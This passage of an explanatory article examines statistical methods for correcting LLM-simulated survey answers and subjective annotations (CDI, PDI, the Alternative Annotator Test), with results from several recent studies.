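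Most of her recommendations concern work before the survey. An agency that wants to ask about fruit could try three versions of the question on simulated respondents, including "How often do you eat fruit?" and "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?", and look for ambiguity or answers that bunch at one end. Simulations could also show which people the model is least sure about, so that interviewers can concentrate on them, as in CDI. They could help an agency word its invitations, set payments for taking part and predict who will not respond.

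These uses rely on uncorrected simulations, and pretesting depends on how answers change with wording, which Gligorić lists as a weakness. Official diet interviews go over the day several times and ask whether the person forgot anything, because this helps people remember. When Krsteski and colleagues, including Gligorić, did the same with an LLM that had a full demographic profile, its error rose from 10% to 25%. The model added foods each time, whether or not there was anything to remember. An agency that relied on this pretest could have rejected a good interview format.

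The danger is smaller when people later answer the chosen question, since their answers can reveal a bad choice. They can't reveal whether a question the agency discarded was good. Predicting non-response carries a different risk, because Gligorić suggests using the predictions to adjust the survey's design or to weight the final estimates. A wrong prediction would waste some effort if used in the design, but would directly affect the published figure if used for weighting.

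### Substitute or supplement

Hullman and colleagues make a similar distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research with simulated people. Some researchers show that simulated and human results match in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, which looks for ideas worth testing. For confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, they want statistical calibration, their term for methods such as PPI. Hullman co-organised a symposium on these questions at Northwestern University in February 2026, where Gligorić and Broska spoke in the same session, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Validating Generative AI-Based Social Science*.

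They argue against substitution because a good match in one setting cannot rule out bias in another. The first study may have been in the model's training data. Even if it wasn't, errors that differ between groups can distort a comparison, as GPT-4o's did with the climate headlines. To rule out bias, a researcher would need the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Hullman and colleagues are also cautious about exploration. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose both rates are at their highest and 10 of 100 possible interventions work. The simulation would find significant effects for about 8 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90, so an intervention with a significant simulated effect would be no more likely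 to work than one picked at random. The size of the simulated effects is more informative. In two large collections of studies, it correlated with the size of the human effects at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. An agency choosing between invitation letters should therefore compare the sizes of their simulated effects and ignore whether the differences are significant.

They also doubt calibration's practical value, because researchers who have enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably may be just as happy with those answers alone. That will often be true for Gligorić's survey results, since a 7% gain on 100 answers is worth seven more respondents. The argument for calibration is stronger when each respondent is expensive. Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. If costs rose in proportion to the number of respondents, a 14% gain would be worth about $2,800, far more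 than the simulated answers would cost.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful about the models themselves. They name five defects: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, reasoning unlike a human's, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They think all five can be addressed and suggest remedies, such as asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. Like Gligorić, they recommend simulation for pilot studies now, but they expect researchers eventually to run whole studies with it.

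Their best evidence comes from a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people at length and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted a person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Simulators with this much information could correlate much more strongly with real answers than those in the diet study. But somebody has to interview every person first, so the method is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the same panel for many surveys.

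Larger models should help as well. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) scored 45 models on 20 datasets. A score of 100 means that a model matched the human answers exactly, and 0 means that it did no better than treating every option as equally likely. Scores rose steadily with model size. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, today's models probably do better, and the survey paper's results from four small models probably understate what simulation can now add. However, SimBench measures how well a model predicts the answers of a whole group, while the gain from correction depends on how well it predicts differences between the group's members.

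Methods popular in the survey industry are still less accurate for groups than for the whole sample. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report errors of 6.6 points for the whole sample but 10 to 14 points for Democrats, Republicans and independents separately, because the model's estimates for every group were too close to an even split. They published the study with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

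Gligorić's method would still be useful if the models improved. If simulated answers had a correlation of 0.9 with human answers, they would multiply the effective sample size by about five, and the correction would still detect when a model failed on a new question. She disagrees with Anthis and colleagues about studies that have no human answers. They hope that simulation will one day predict the effects of large policies that nobody can test on people. In such studies, a researcher would have nothing to correct the model with and would have to trust it.

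## Rating texts on which people disagree

The corrections described so far treat the human label as the truth. Annotators may disagree over a few articles, but the researcher settles this by majority vote. With offensiveness or politeness, the disagreement may itself be worth studying. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, give the example of a Reddit comment that calls women's studies "dumb". Eight people rated it from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive). The four under 45 gave it an average of 4.5, and the four older ones an average of 2. If 3 or more counts as offensive, the majority label is "offensive", and the label doesn't reflect the older raters' view. Age doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since two raters aged 50–54 gave the comment a 1 and a 5.

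### One target for each group

In perspective-driven inference (PDI), the target quantity is a list with one mean for each group of raters:

θ* = (θ*₁, θ*₂, …, θ*ₖ)

Here θ*₁ might be the average rating from people aged 18–34, θ*₂ the average from those aged 35–49, and so on. Each data point pairs a text with a rater whose gender, age and education the researcher knows.

The usual way to get such means from an LLM is persona prompting, or telling the model to answer as, say, a woman aged 50–54 with a college degree. PDI can use either these answers or the model's ordinary ones, treating them as guesses and correcting them separately for each group.

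Like CDI, PDI starts with a random batch of human ratings and then collects more where its error model predicts the LLM will be wrong. But PDI's error model uses the rater's demographics instead of the LLM's confidence, so it targets raters whose views the LLM predicts badly rather than hard texts. PDI also concentrates ratings more heavily on pairs with high predicted error, because a pair's chance of selection is proportional to the predicted squared error rather than its square root. Finally, PDI applies a weighted correction like CDI's within each group.

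### Results with GPT-5.2

Mehrotra and colleagues took 1,000 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments and 1,000 politeness ratings of emails from POPQUORN, a public dataset that records who gave each rating. In each of 20 trials, they revealed 200 human ratings, the first 100 chosen at random. They treated each group's mean over all 1,000 ratings as its true value. The table gives the offensiveness results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with average errors in percentage points.

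| Method | Average coverage | Error, 18–34 | Error, 35–49 | Error, 50+ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM only, plain question | 12% | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| LLM only, persona | 13% | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| LLM only, ten rated examples | 53% | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Corrected, random selection | 95% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| PDI | 95% | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

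Correcting each group separately makes a large difference, but choosing raters by predicted error does not. PDI's error was slightly lower than random selection's for raters aged 50 and over, and higher for everyone else. The pattern was the same for politeness, where PDI's error was 11.2 points against random selection's 13.6 for the oldest group, but 7.1 against 6.4 on average. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this and present PDI as a way to improve estimates for the hardest groups, not as a better method overall.

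Twenty trials are enough to show that the uncorrected intervals fail. With the plain question, the interval for the oldest group contained the true mean in only 3 of the 20 trials, which rules out real coverage much above 38%. Twenty trials are too few to rank the two corrected methods on coverage, because a result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with real coverage anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

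The 20 trials are also too few to establish PDI's advantage for older raters. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average over 20 trials has a standard error of about a sixth of its size, or 0.9 points here. The difference between 5.2 and 5.6 is well within that, and even the 2.4-point difference on politeness could be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why PDI's error among the youngest raters was three times as high as with random selection.

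A smaller sample can't explain it either, because PDI collected 85 ratings from this group on average and random selection collected 87. The likely cause is the weighting. The error model also uses traits such as gender and education, so two raters of the same age can have very different chances of selection. A few ratings with large weights can then dominate the group's estimate.

A quota is simpler than PDI and might improve estimates for older raters more. On politeness, PDI raised their number of ratings per trial from about 9 to 12. A researcher who knew in advance that this group mattered could set a quota of 40, which would roughly halve the error. Learning where to sample is more useful when the researcher doesn't know for which groups the model is inaccurate. The statistical guarantee holds for large samples, so it may not hold for small groups. With 9 ratings from the oldest group,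 the random-selection intervals covered the true politeness mean in 17 of 20 trials.

### Newer models and persona prompts

The same study compares eight models without correction, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best coverage for any model, prompt and task was 73%. Median coverage was 45% for politeness and 9% for offensiveness. More capable models were not always more accurate. With ten rated examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 13.1 points on offensiveness, compared with 5.3 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

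These coverage figures can't be compared with the GPT-5.2 results above. GPT-5.2's uncorrected politeness ratings had 88–93% coverage in the main results but 36–64% in the comparison of models, although the average errors were similar. Mehrotra and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison seems to use intervals based on all 1,000 LLM ratings, which would be narrower around the same wrong value.

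Compared with the plain question, persona prompts raised the error on offensiveness for six of the eight models and on politeness for four. The largest increase was Claude Haiku 4.5's, from 28.9 to 48.4 points. Rated examples usually worked better, probably because they show the model how people use the scale, which a demographic label does not.

### Whether models err more for some groups

PDI's way of choosing raters can help only if the LLM's error depends on who is rating. In simulated data with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, it gave better estimates for the minority and slightly worse ones for the majority. The improvement for the minority was especially large when the model's error rates for the two groups differed by more than 20 points. The paper is inconsistent about how much human labeling this advantage requires. The main text reports an advantage only when people label at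 least 20% of the items, but the appendix reports the largest advantage at small budgets.

Real differences may be smaller than the simulated ones. Mehrotra and colleagues used three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, to test whether the error rate of the open model GPT-OSS-120B varied with raters' gender, age, ethnicity or other traits. No difference remained statistically significant after correcting for 21 tests (their table lists 24, which doesn't change the result). Two of the p-values were below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Some groups were small, so the tests could have missed real differences of ten percentage points.

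They ran PDI only on the sarcasm data, which had the largest gap. The model got 38% of Black raters' labels wrong, compared with 23–30% for other groups. PDI collected 38% more ratings from Black raters, but the error for that group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points, which was again within the noise.

A model can have similar error rates for two groups and still be more biased for one than the other. In the hate speech data, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled each tweet about Brexit. One group marked 5% of the sampled tweets as hate speech and the other marked 21%. With the plain question, the model's error rates for the two groups were close, at 17% and 21%. But the model gives a tweet the same label whoever the rater is, so its bias must differ between the groups by about 16 points. If it marked 20% of tweets, for example, that share would be nearly right for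 one group and 15 points too high for the other. PDI's sampling can gain little when the error rates are this close, but each group still needs its own correction.

The same distinction limits a more reassuring result from Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual human labels in four datasets, including both POPQUORN tasks. Their measure of agreement between model and rater varied little by gender, race or education, with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. The direction of the differences also changed between datasets. For example, the models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed with each other about a text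 was by far the best predictor of agreement between model and rater.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers label data with LLMs. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that these models are wrong about individual labels roughly equally often for the groups they tested. That can still leave a large bias in one group's mean, as in the hate speech data. They also did not test age, which had the clearest differences in POPQUORN. The strong effect of disagreement is partly arithmetic, as they acknowledge, because any label matches only half the raters when they split evenly over a text.

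### Predicting a group's view instead of rating as a member

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that LLMs can be better than people at estimating what a group thinks. They ask the model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to pretend to be a woman. They tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. For men, women and non-binary people, one estimate from a GPT model was closer to the group's real percentage than one person's guess. It was about as accurate on women's views as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

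The model can be far from accurate and still estimate a group's view better than a small panel, because one person's rating is a poor estimate of the group's view. Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the average of k women's answers has a variance of 0.21/k. If the model's estimate is typically 20 points off, its squared error is 0.04, about the same as for a panel of five women.

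Amin and colleagues expect LLMs to do best when the group is broad, when the researcher can afford only a few ratings per text, or when the alternative is asking outsiders to guess. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose as the groups became more specific, and was generally larger for less common groups. People predicted the differences between men's and non-binary people's views of a comment better than most models did. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model judged the comment against a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions.

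This result is compatible with Gligorić's position because Amin and colleagues estimate the group's view of each comment, while PDI estimates the group's average over a whole collection. If 1,000 women each rate one comment, their individual differences largely cancel and the average is within about 3 points of the truth, but averaging does not remove a bias in the model's estimates.

A researcher could also combine the two methods. The correction works with any prediction, so the researcher could ask the model for the group's likely view and use that answer instead of a persona's rating. Neither paper tests this combination, but it would increase precision if the model's estimates followed people's ratings more closely than the persona's ratings do.

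### Standing in for one annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the replacement test that Gligorić criticises. It needs at least three people to label 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the LLM match the remaining annotators on each item. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. The LLM "wins" against that person if its share is significantly higher after adding an allowance for being cheaper, which is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half the annotators.

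Gligorić is right that a pass puts "no bounds on validity". As with the news archive, a model can agree well with people and still be biased. Suppose three annotators each disagree with the consensus on a random 20% of articles. The LLM disagrees with it on only 8%, but always by calling a neutral article left-leaning. It matches the other annotators better than any one person does, so it should pass easily, yet it overstates the share of left-leaning articles by 8 percentage points.

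The bias also differs between models, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows for regressions, so two models could both pass and lead to different findings.

The test can favour the wrong model when people disagree about the texts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal LLM under their test always returns the majority label. If 60% of raters found each comment in a collection offensive, the ideal LLM would label every comment offensive and put the share of offensive ratings at 100%. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem, call for other methods for subjective tasks, and suggest a version of the test that gives minority opinions more weight.

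A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), shows the problem in real data. The test replaces one of three human labels on each item with the LLM's and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. On ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all raters: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma passed. The other three failed for Latinx raters, which the pooled results did not show. A failure can also mean that the evidence was too weak, so this doesn't prove that the three models misjudge Latinx views.

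Calderon and colleagues say that their test and the statistical corrections serve different purposes. The test suits a researcher who needs a usable label for every item, for instance to train another model, since PPI and its successors correct an overall estimate without changing individual labels. But Calderon and colleagues also write that researchers who have applied the test can "confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work". That claim is too strong for a study that estimates a share or a regression coefficient. If the items in the test were a random sample, such a study can reuse their human labels to measure the model's bias and subtract it.
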